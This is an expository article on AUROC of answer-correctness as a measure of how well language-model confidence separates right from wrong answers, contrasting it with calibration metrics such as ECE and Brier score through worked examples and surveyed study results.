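# AUROC of answer-correctness as a measure of language model calibration, and its relation to correlation

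## What does it mean for a language model to know what it knows, and how is that scored?

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of answer-correctness measures how well a language model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers ask the model a set of questions, attach a confidence score to each answer, and grade the answers. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It runs from 0 to 1, and scores unrelated to correctness give 0.5. Psychologists and radiologists used the term long before anyone applied it to language models.

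AUROC often serves as a test of whether a model "knows what it knows". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, connect that idea with honesty, because a system can report its confidence faithfully only if it can tell what it knows from what it does not. AUROC is calculated only from the model's confidence in each answer and whether that answer was correct, so a high score does not imply awareness. The score is high when correct answers tend to receive higher confidence than incorrect ones.

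Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, write each result as a triple: an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the answer's *correctness*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The share of correct answers is the model's *accuracy*, p, also called the base rate of correctness. The grades may come from an answer key, a string comparison, or a second language model, which can recognise "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" as the same answer. *Confidence* here means any number attached to an answer that should rise with the chance that the answer is correct, and it need not be a probability.

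### Where the confidence comes from

The confidence measure that takes the least computation is **token probability**. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each one from the text before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often average the log-probabilities over the tokens instead, though *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) finds little theoretical justification for doing so. The paper also points out a deeper problem, which is that the probability applies to one exact wording, and many wordings can make the same claim. If a model splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", each sentence gets a modest probability even though nearly all of the probability is on Paris.

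Multiple-choice questions avoid the paraphrase problem because each option has a single label, but one set of probabilities can still yield several confidences. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) audits Laya and Jev, two "typed decision models" that return a probability for every option on a list supplied by the caller. Laya returns both the probability of the top option and a confidence computed from the list's entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. With three or more options, the two measures can rank answers differently. Suppose one answer comes with probabilities 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225, and another with 0.50, 0.50 and 0. The first has the higher top probability, but the second has the higher entropy-based confidence because its probability is spread over only two options. The two measures can therefore give different AUROCs on the same answers.

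Another approach is to have the model judge its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues sample an answer, put it back into a prompt as a "proposed answer" with the options True and False, and take the probability of True, which they call **P(True)**. P(True) concerns the claim rather than its wording. Without worked examples in the prompt, it tended to stay near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples helped, and on short-answer tasks it also helped to show the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one. Kadavath and colleagues also introduce **P(IK)**, for "I know", which a model produces from the question alone. They trained it on the share of 30 sampled answers to each question that were right. AUROC therefore measures how well P(IK) ranks questions and how well P(True) ranks answers.

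**Verbalised confidence** is confidence that a model states in words or digits. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow each arithmetic answer with a confidence such as "61%" or "Medium". The training labels were GPT-3's accuracy on each type of problem, so easy sums got high confidence and long multiplications got low confidence. They acknowledge that this produces some bad labels. For example, 10 × 10 = 100 might get low confidence because GPT-3 finds most two-digit multiplications hard. Verbalised confidence works with any model that outputs text, even when its token probabilities are unavailable.

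**Agreement among a model's samples** is a further signal. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and checks how often the answers agree. Kuhn and colleagues compare the answers by meaning. They group two answers together if each entails the other, according to a smaller language model trained to detect entailment, then add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over groups, called *semantic entropy*. In their example, three answers to a question about France's capital have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the semantic entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first two form one group with probability 0.9, and the semantic entropy is 0.33. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models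 using semantic entropy*, developed the method to detect confabulations, their word for answers that are both arbitrary and wrong. A simpler variant uses the share of samples in a group as the confidence in that group's answer.

Finally, a researcher can bypass the output by training a **probe**, a small classifier that predicts whether the model's answer will be right. The probe takes as input the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while producing its output. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model specialised in forecasting real-world events, without changing the model itself. Training a probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of graded answers.

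These signals are not interchangeable. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares three of them on 99 trivia questions per model. For a DeepSeek model, the AUROC was 0.956 with verbalised confidence, 0.920 with P(True) and 0.765 with agreement among samples. For Claude Sonnet, the corresponding figures were 0.937, 0.959 and 0.790. DeepSeek's accuracy was 0.909, which leaves about nine wrong answers, so the small gap between its verbalised confidence and P(True) is weak evidence that one is better. Sample agreement trails by more, and does so in both models. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found something closer to the reverse. Averaged over five models, token probability and semantic uncertainty discriminated better than confidence conveyed in language on every dataset. No signal seems to be best in general. An AUROC describes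 a model together with a particular signal and set of questions, so a statement such as "the model has an AUROC of 0.8" is incomplete unless it names both.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good in two ways. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Formally, with C for confidence and Y for correctness, a model is perfectly calibrated if

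$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. A single answer given with 80% confidence is either right or wrong, and neither result shows that the 80% was mistaken.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct from wrong answers, whatever the scale of the scores. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, stress that neither calibration nor discrimination implies the other, and criticise earlier work on semantic uncertainty for mostly testing discrimination alone. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help pick out the errors. If a model instead attaches 0.99 to every correct answer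 and 0.98 to every wrong one, it discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because the answers it gives 0.98 are all wrong. Real cases are less extreme. On 3,020 forecasts, Sarfati and colleagues measured nearly equal AUROCs for their probe (0.756) and the same model's verbalised confidence (0.758), but the average calibration gap of the verbalised confidence was about twice as large.

A small invented example helps with the definitions. Suppose a model answers ten questions. Six answers are correct, with confidences

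0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60,

and four are wrong, with confidences

0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50.

The mean confidence is 0.805 and the accuracy is 0.60. The model is overconfident by about 20 percentage points overall.

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) makes that comparison at each level of confidence. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy within each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

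$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, acc(b) is the accuracy in the bin and conf(b) is its mean confidence. With ten bins of equal width, each distinct confidence in the example falls into its own bin. Two of the three answers at 0.95 are correct, so that bin has an accuracy of 0.667 and a gap of 0.283, and it contributes 0.3 × 0.283 = 0.085. The other five occupied bins contribute 0.020, 0.060, 0.070, 0.040 and 0.050, so the ECE is 0.325. With five wider bins the same ten answers give 0.205, because in a wide bin a correct low-confidence answer can offset an incorrect one. The choice of bins matters less with thousands of answers, but it still has some effect. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. The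 survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reads the first E in ECE as "estimated" rather than "expected", since the computed value is an estimate from a finite sample.

The **Brier score** needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (C_i - Y_i)^2$$

At 0.95 confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.9025 and a correct one scores 0.0025, where lower is better. The ten answers average 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would get by giving every answer 50% confidence. The wrong answers at 0.95 and 0.80 account for most of the total.

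The Brier score rewards *sharpness*, meaning confidences close to 0 or 1, as well as calibration. Lin and colleagues point out that a perfectly calibrated model can therefore still score above zero. A constant confidence of 60% on the ten questions would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.24. Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, because Brom sums the squared errors over all the options of a question, not just the chosen one, which changes the scale.

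### The ROC curve

Discrimination has its own construction, which begins with a rule for using confidence. Fix a threshold τ, accept every answer whose confidence is at least τ, and set the rest aside. This is *selective answering*, and any threshold has two consequences: it lets through some share of the correct answers and some share of the wrong ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) writes the two shares as

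$$\text{TPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{correct answers with } C \ge \tau}{\text{all correct answers}}, \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong answers with } C \ge \tau}{\text{all wrong answers}}.$$

A "positive" here is an accepted answer, and it is a true positive if the answer is correct. The true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of all correct answers that are accepted, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of all wrong answers that are accepted. The FPR differs from the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong.

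A very high threshold accepts no answers, so both shares are 0. Lowering it to each of the ten answers' confidences in turn gives the following.

| Threshold τ | Correct answers at this score | Wrong answers at this score | Share of correct accepted | Share of wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 2/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0 | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 5/6 | 3/4 |
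| 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 6/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 6/6 | 4/4 |

The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the share of correct answers accepted (vertical) against the share of wrong answers accepted (horizontal), with straight lines joining the points from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The curve goes straight up at a step that admits only correct answers and straight to the right at one that admits only wrong answers. It slopes where correct and wrong answers share a score, as at 0.95 and 0.80, because the same step admits both.

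An ideal signal gives every correct answer a higher score than every wrong one, so its ROC curve runs up the left edge to the top-left corner and then along the top. If a signal is unrelated to correctness, lowering the threshold accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and the curve follows the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. The area under the curve measures where a signal lies between these extremes, without requiring a choice of threshold.

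In the example there are four wrong answers, so the area falls into four vertical strips, each one quarter wide. The strip from 0 to 1/4 lies under the sloping line from 0 to 2/6 and has an average height of 1/6. The strip from 1/4 to 2/4 rises from 4/6 to 5/6, with an average of 4.5/6. Next comes a flat strip at 5/6, and the last one is flat at 6/6. The area is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{4.5}{6} + \tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{6}{6}\right) = \tfrac{16.5}{24} = 0.6875.$$

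### The same number from pairs

The 24 in that denominator is the number of ways to pair one of the six correct answers with one of the four wrong ones. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the area in terms of such pairs for radiologists, who were then plotting ROC curves for imaging methods without a clear account of what the area meant. Building on earlier work by Green and Swets and by Bamber, they showed that the area under the ROC curve equals the probability of ranking a random diseased subject and a random healthy one in the right order. It also equals the Wilcoxon (or Mann–Whitney) statistic, which statisticians already used to test whether values in one group tend to exceed values in another. For language models, correct answers correspond to the diseased subjects and wrong answers to the healthy ones.

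The procedure is to compare every correct answer with every wrong one. A pair scores 1 if the correct answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two are equal, and 0 if the wrong answer has the higher confidence. The average over all pairs is the AUROC. As a probability, with C⁺ the confidence of a random correct answer and C⁻ that of a random wrong one,

$$A = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C^+ = C^-).$$

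For the ten answers:

- Each correct answer at 0.95 ties with the wrong answer at 0.95 and beats the other three, for 3.5 points. There are two of them, which makes 7.
- Each correct answer at 0.90 loses to the wrong answer at 0.95 and beats the rest, for 3 points. The two together make 6.
- The correct answer at 0.80 loses once, ties once and wins twice: 2.5.
- The correct answer at 0.60 beats only the wrong answer at 0.50: 1.

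Of the 24 pairs, fifteen are in the right order, six are in the wrong order, and three are ties. Counting each tie as half, the total is 16.5 out of 24, or 0.6875 again.

The pair count matches the area under the ROC curve because adding up the vertical strips under the curve amounts to counting the pairs. Each strip corresponds to one wrong answer, and its average height is the share of correct answers that score higher, with ties counted as half because the curve slopes there. For instance, the wrong answer at 0.80 scores below four of the six correct answers and ties with one, which gives the height of 4.5/6 found above.

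Hanley and McNeil checked the equivalence on real ratings. A single reader had graded CT images of 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal"; 58 of the patients were healthy and 51 were not. The ratings scored 2,642 points out of a possible 2,958, one for each pairing of a healthy patient with an unhealthy one. That gives an area of 0.893, the same figure they got by measuring the area under the plotted points. A smooth curve, fitted on the assumption that suspicion is normally distributed in each group, gave 0.911. They attribute the difference to the coarseness of the five-step scale. The equivalence does not depend on the shape of the two distributions, because the count uses only the order of the scores.

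The quantity has several names. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) calls it "type 2 AUROC", following research on metacognition, where *type 1* refers to performance on the task and *type 2* to how well confidence tracks that performance. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) uses "correctness AUROC" and warns that it is not a diagnostic AUROC. The distinction matters in medicine, where both may appear. A diagnostic AUROC compares patients who have a disease with those who do not, while a correctness AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, whatever the disease.

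### Reading the value

An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, so some threshold accepts all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. Brom remarks that confidence would be proof of correctness only at this value. The typed decision models in his audit had AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96.

At an AUROC of 0.5, confidence is no better than a coin toss for telling which answer in a pair is correct. A model gets exactly 0.5 if it gives every answer the same confidence, since all its pairs are ties, and about 0.5 if its confidences vary widely but are unrelated to correctness.

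Values in between are easiest to understand as a bet, as Sarfati and colleagues suggest. A bettor is given one correct and one wrong answer, drawn at random, and bets that the one with the higher confidence is correct, tossing a coin if they are equal. The AUROC is the share of these bets won in the long run. The model in the ten-answer example would win about 69% of them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* reports values of about 0.75 for small Qwen models after a fine-tuning method named ESMA, which is halfway between chance (0.5) and perfection (1).

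AUROC can take any value from 0 to 1. Some papers, such as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, give the range as 0.5 to 1, which covers only signals at least as good as chance. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher scores than correct ones. This can happen by bad luck in a small sample. A common cause is a score that runs in the wrong direction. Semantic entropy, for example, measures uncertainty, so its sign must be changed before it can serve as a confidence score. Reversing the order of the scores turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so the ten answers scored backwards would give 0.3125. A value far below 0.5 on a large sample therefore contains as much information about correctness as one equally far above it.

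## Why do researchers use AUROC to judge this?

Researchers most often use AUROC because many confidence signals rank answers sensibly without being probabilities. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They compare verbalised confidence, which models often state on a skewed scale, with the share of repeated samples that agree on an answer. If three of five samples agree, the share is 0.6, but that need not be the probability that the answer is right. ECE and the Brier score would treat it as a probability and penalise the signal if such answers were right 90% of the time. AUROC depends only on whether correct answers tend to have higher shares than wrong ones.

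Semantic entropy has no fixed upper limit, so a researcher cannot compute an ECE from it without first choosing a formula that turns entropies into probabilities and fitting that formula to graded answers. Computing an AUROC only requires reversing the sign. Kadavath and colleagues also computed AUROCs directly from a model's average loss per token on its own answer, which is high when the model gave those tokens low probability, and from the entropy of its answers, estimated from 200 samples per question.

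Most of the pairs that AUROC compares are answers to different questions, so a score has to mean roughly the same thing on every question. Answer entropy did not meet this requirement on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where Kadavath and colleagues found that its AUROC fell as models got larger. Larger models often wrote several different programs that were all correct, so varied answers were no longer a sign of error. Answer length can cause a similar problem, so they averaged the loss over tokens. Harder problems often need longer answers, and the total loss would partly have measured length.

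### Changing the scale

AUROC stays the same under any strictly increasing change of scale. If f is strictly increasing, then

$$f(C^+) > f(C^-) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad C^+ > C^-,$$

and ties remain ties, so every pair scores what it did before. Halving all ten confidences in the earlier example lowers their mean from 0.805 to about 0.40. With an accuracy of 0.60, the model goes from overconfident to underconfident, but its AUROC is still 0.6875.

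This is attractive because a bad scale is often easy to repair, while a bad ordering is not. Kadavath and colleagues looked at a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that makes a model helpful and harmless in conversation. Its probabilities seemed badly miscalibrated on three evaluations. Applying one temperature, T = 2.5, to all three largely fixed the problem. For a signal with two options, such as P(True), a temperature divides the log-odds by T:

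$$\log\frac{P'}{1-P'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

P′ rises whenever P does, so no temperature can change the AUROC of P(True).

With three or more options, the guarantee no longer holds. The two answers in the earlier example have probabilities 0.55, 0.225, 0.225 and 0.50, 0.50, 0. A temperature of 2 lowers the first answer's top probability to 0.44 but leaves the second's at 0.50, which reverses their order. The guarantee requires applying the same function of the score to every answer.

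*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses an adjustment that does not meet this condition. The adjustment divides the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all valid labels, which removes the probability the model gave to other text. That total differs between questions, so the division can reorder the answers. The adjustment raised AUROC by up to 33.1% on classification tasks.

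Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that verbalised confidence generally remained poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling. In a preliminary study, they also had 181 people take a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model. Most participants saw a confidence next to each of the model's answers, and some described using their own cut-offs. One grew sceptical of answers below 50%, and another investigated those below 45%. Halving every displayed number would have changed what these people did but left the AUROC the same. AUROC's insensitivity to scale is therefore an advantage when an engineer sets the threshold from graded data, but a drawback when a reader takes the percentage at face value.

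### When most answers are right

A model that is nearly always right can get a good ECE or Brier score by giving every answer 100% confidence. Xie and colleagues measured an accuracy of 96.36% and an ECE of 0.026 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. If the model had given every answer 100% confidence, its ECE and Brier score would both have been 0.036, which looks excellent, but its confidence would have been useless for finding the errors. Constant confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5, whereas the model's actual confidence had an AUROC of 0.787.

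The same model showed the opposite pattern on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Accuracy was 72.99% and ECE was 0.181, about seven times worse than on GSM8K, but AUROC was higher at 0.859. A researcher who wanted to find errors and looked only at ECE would have wrongly concluded that the model's confidence was more useful on GSM8K.

The problem also arises with models that are nearly always wrong. Kadavath and colleagues note that their smallest models failed almost every problem on some tasks, and so got very low Brier scores by giving every answer a P(True) near zero. They give a similar warning about their Brier scores on GSM8K, where questions the model got wrong dominate the average.

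AUROC avoids this because it compares correct answers only with wrong ones, so the number of each does not matter. Copying every correct answer ten times would leave it unchanged. But a more accurate model also gets different questions right, and its remaining errors may be harder to spot. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by having models of one size judge answers written by models of another. Answers from smaller models were always easier to sort into right and wrong, whatever the size of the judge. If two models differ in accuracy, a difference in AUROC may therefore reflect their answers as well as their ability to assess them. High accuracy also leaves few errors for the comparison. For example, a model with 96.36% accuracy on the 1,319 questions of the GSM8K test set gets only 48 wrong.

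### Choosing which answers to accept

Kapoor and colleagues justify AUROC by its link to selective answering, since a high value indicates that confidence can be used to separate the answers likely to be correct from the rest. In the ten-answer example, accepting only answers with confidence of 0.90 or more keeps five answers, four of them correct, and raises accuracy from 60% to 80%.

Xie and colleagues applied the same idea to retrieval. Their system answered TriviaQA questions and fetched background documents only when the model's confidence was low. It achieved 95% of the maximum accuracy gain from retrieval with 58% of the retrievals. Fewer retrievals were enough because low confidence identified the questions where the documents would help.

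AUROC, however, averages over thresholds, while a system in use applies only one, so Farquhar and colleagues added a measure closer to practical use. The *rejection accuracy at X%* is a model's accuracy on the X% of questions where it is most confident, and the *area under the rejection accuracy curve* (AURAC) summarises this over all values of X. AURAC depends more on the model's overall accuracy than AUROC does, because a model that is usually right has high accuracy at every X.

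They also report a case where the better method depends on the threshold. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-documented people, and the researchers marked 150 factual claims from the biographies as true or false. A version of semantic entropy had a clearly higher AUROC and AURAC than P(True). When the system rejected only a few claims, the remaining claims were also more accurate with semantic entropy, but once it rejected the most doubtful 20%, they were slightly more accurate with P(True).

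The accuracy of accepted answers also depends on the overall share of wrong answers. Suppose each of the four wrong answers in the ten-answer example occurred ten times. The AUROC would still be 0.6875, but the 0.90 threshold would accept four correct answers and ten wrong ones, for an accuracy of 29%. AUROC's insensitivity to the base rate protects it from inflated scores, but it also means that a user can't work out from AUROC how many accepted answers will be right. This is one reason to doubt its value in deployment.

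### How the practice spread, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers made AUROC a routine measure of language models' confidence. Their figures are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

Kadavath and colleagues tested four Anthropic models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on trivia questions, arithmetic problems, GSM8K, filling in the missing word of a passage (LAMBADA), and writing Python functions. Discrimination sometimes improved while calibration got worse, and their measures included both AUROC and the Brier score, which captures discrimination and calibration together. The worked examples improved the calibration of P(True) more than its AUROC. Even without real examples from the task, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(True) noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones, but it was above 50% for almost every arithmetic answer.

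The P(IK) results in "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" show most clearly what AUROC and the Brier score each contribute. The researchers trained one 52-billion-parameter classifier on TriviaQA alone and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions. They counted a question as known if more than half of the model's 30 sampled answers were right. Neither classifier was trained on GSM8K.

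| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The classifier trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions better than trivia questions, but its Brier score on arithmetic was worse because its probability scale did not carry over to the new task. The arithmetic set runs from one-digit sums to three-digit multiplications, so easy problems are simple to distinguish from hard ones. On LAMBADA, the classifier gave low values to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 of a constant 50%. It still ranked answers slightly better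 than chance, with an AUROC of 0.606.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) reflects a model's own knowledge or only the general difficulty of a question. They took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with different pretraining data, and trained each to predict A's successes on trivia and, separately, B's. Both models predicted A's successes with an AUROC of 0.863. For B's successes, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. The researchers call these results mixed but encouraging. Only B predicted its own successes better than the other model did, so the experiment is weak evidence of privileged self-knowledge.

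Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on TriviaQA and CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, using OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters. It predicted correctness better than ordinary entropy, similarity of wording among the samples, or P(True), and its advantage grew with model size. The method depends on an entailment model to recognise when two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues checked this model's judgements by hand on 300 generated answers and found them right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

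In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues described AUROC as widely used. They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and maths word problems. They withheld the passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given them. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, which is better evidence for the method than the average alone.

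The AUROC supports the claim that variation in a model's answers predicts its errors. This is narrower than Farquhar and colleagues' conclusion that language models are even better at knowing what they don't know than Kadavath and colleagues had argued. Variation doesn't predict errors that a model repeats consistently, because these produce low entropy. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat their figures as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, since the wrong answers in the test include other kinds of mistakes.

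Kapoor and colleagues trained models to predict whether an answer was right, rather than only measuring the confidence they already had. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat versions of all three. For each model, they collected about 20,000 questions with graded answers to train on. Their main test was MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, which they also converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions. Around 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat confidence measures that involved no training. The best variant adjusted the model's internal features and asked it in words whether the answer was correct. A classifier on top of unchanged features did less well, especially on open-ended questions.

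ECE and AUROC can respond differently to the same change. In one of their checks, adding a penalty that kept the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the original model's lowered ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716.

The researchers tested whether the training carried over to 62 easy programming problems, a type of task absent from the training data. For Mistral 7B, AUROC rose from 0.662 with an untrained true-or-false prompt to 0.851 after fine-tuning. For LLaMA-2 7B, it rose from 0.569 to 0.800, but this is very weak evidence because the model solved only two of the 62 problems (3.2%).

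They also had models judge each other's answers. Mistral 7B had a higher AUROC for LLaMA-2 7B's answers than LLaMA-2 7B had for its own, which is evidence against the idea that models have privileged self-knowledge. They conclude that what a model learns about correctness is probably not specific to itself, and that one strong model could supply confidences for several others.

### Results from 2026

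Newer models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they may consider and discard several candidate answers in a single attempt. This changes what repeated sampling can add. Del and colleagues wanted to know how much, if at all, further samples improve these models' confidence estimates, because each sample requires another full chain of reasoning.

They tested three open reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. The 17 tasks covered mathematics, other STEM subjects and humanities, mostly as multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. For every question they generated ten independent samples, each with an answer and a stated confidence. They drew K of the ten at random, took the majority answer, and computed three signals for it: the mean confidence stated by the samples that gave that answer, the share of samples that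 gave it, and the average of these two. They repeated the draw many times to see how much the AUROC varied by chance. The averages over models and tasks were as follows.

| Signal | Samples (K) | Mathematics | Other STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Verbalised confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Verbalised confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
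| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining verbalised confidence with agreement helped more than collecting more samples for either one. The combination had a higher average AUROC with two samples than either signal alone had with eight.

Part of the explanation is that agreement between two samples is very coarse. The share can only be 1 or ½, so many pairs of correct and wrong answers tie. If a⁺ is the proportion of correct answers on which both samples agree, and a⁻ is the same proportion for wrong answers, the AUROC reduces to

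$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + a^+ - a^-).$$

The STEM figure of 0.666 therefore means that agreement was about 33 percentage points more common among correct answers than among incorrect ones. Stated confidence can break the remaining ties. Del and colleagues also found that the two signals ranked answers least alike when there were few samples. The rankings differed more in mathematics than in other subjects, and combining the signals helped most in mathematics.

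Stretching the values of a single signal doesn't change its AUROC. But averaging two signals uses their actual values, so stretching the stated confidences could change how the combined score orders the answers. This seems to have mattered little in these experiments, because any weighting that kept some of both signals gave nearly the same AUROC.

Moving from one stated confidence to the two-sample combination improves the mathematics average by 0.129, compared with 0.064 in both STEM and humanities. Much of that lead comes from AIME, an American school mathematics competition that supplied only 60 problems but counts for a third of the mathematics average. For gpt-oss-20b on AIME, single-sample verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.576, with a standard deviation of 0.211 across draws. Without AIME, the mathematics gain falls to 0.079. Mathematics still benefits more than STEM and humanities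 from going on to eight samples.

Del and colleagues also report that agreement never overtakes verbalised confidence within eight samples, which is true on average but not on every task. In law, agreement reached 0.668 with eight samples, compared with 0.594 for verbalised confidence. Agreement was also ahead on AIME, and slightly ahead in physics and engineering.

The wording of the request for confidence also affected the AUROC. Del and colleagues tried six ways of asking, some during the answer and some in a separate pass over the finished reasoning. In mathematics, the AUROCs ranged from 0.676 to 0.738. Simply asking for a confidence gave 0.732, while asking the model to reflect on its certainty gave 0.694. The main experiments used the reflective prompt, so they probably understate how well verbalised confidence can separate correct from incorrect answers in mathematics.

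Xie and colleagues used probabilities from a single answer instead of repeated samples. For classification tasks, they used the normalised label probability. For open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", much as in P(True). Averaged over seven tasks, AUROC ranged from 0.749 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.810 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an AUROC of 0.806, almost the same as the larger Qwen3, although its accuracy was seven points lower.

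Further supervised training raised the smaller Qwen3's average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. The training and test data covered the same seven tasks, so the result shows what is possible on familiar kinds of question. Training the same model with reinforcement learning, or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, made its confidence less reliable.

The largest models in these two studies have about 30 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial systems. In the trivia comparison described earlier, Claude Sonnet and a DeepSeek model had AUROCs above 0.93 for verbalised confidence, but on only 99 questions each. AUROC also depends heavily on how confidence is measured, even for similar models on the same test. On GSM8K, Del and colleagues measured 0.671 for a single stated confidence from Qwen3-30B-A3B, while Xie and colleagues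 got 0.787 from the "Yes" and "No" probabilities of a Qwen3 model of the same size.

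## Can a model rank its answers well and still be badly calibrated?

Yes. The reverse is also possible, and a perfectly calibrated model may be unable to rank its answers at all. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, give the example of a model whose confidence is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. Its AUROC is 1, but if half its answers are right, then

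$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|1 - 0.9| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|0 - 0.8| = 0.45.$$

A model can also be well calibrated and rank its answers no better than chance. If it always states its average accuracy as its confidence, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn in *CALIBER* that ECE alone can mislead for this reason, and they also report AUROC and the Brier score.

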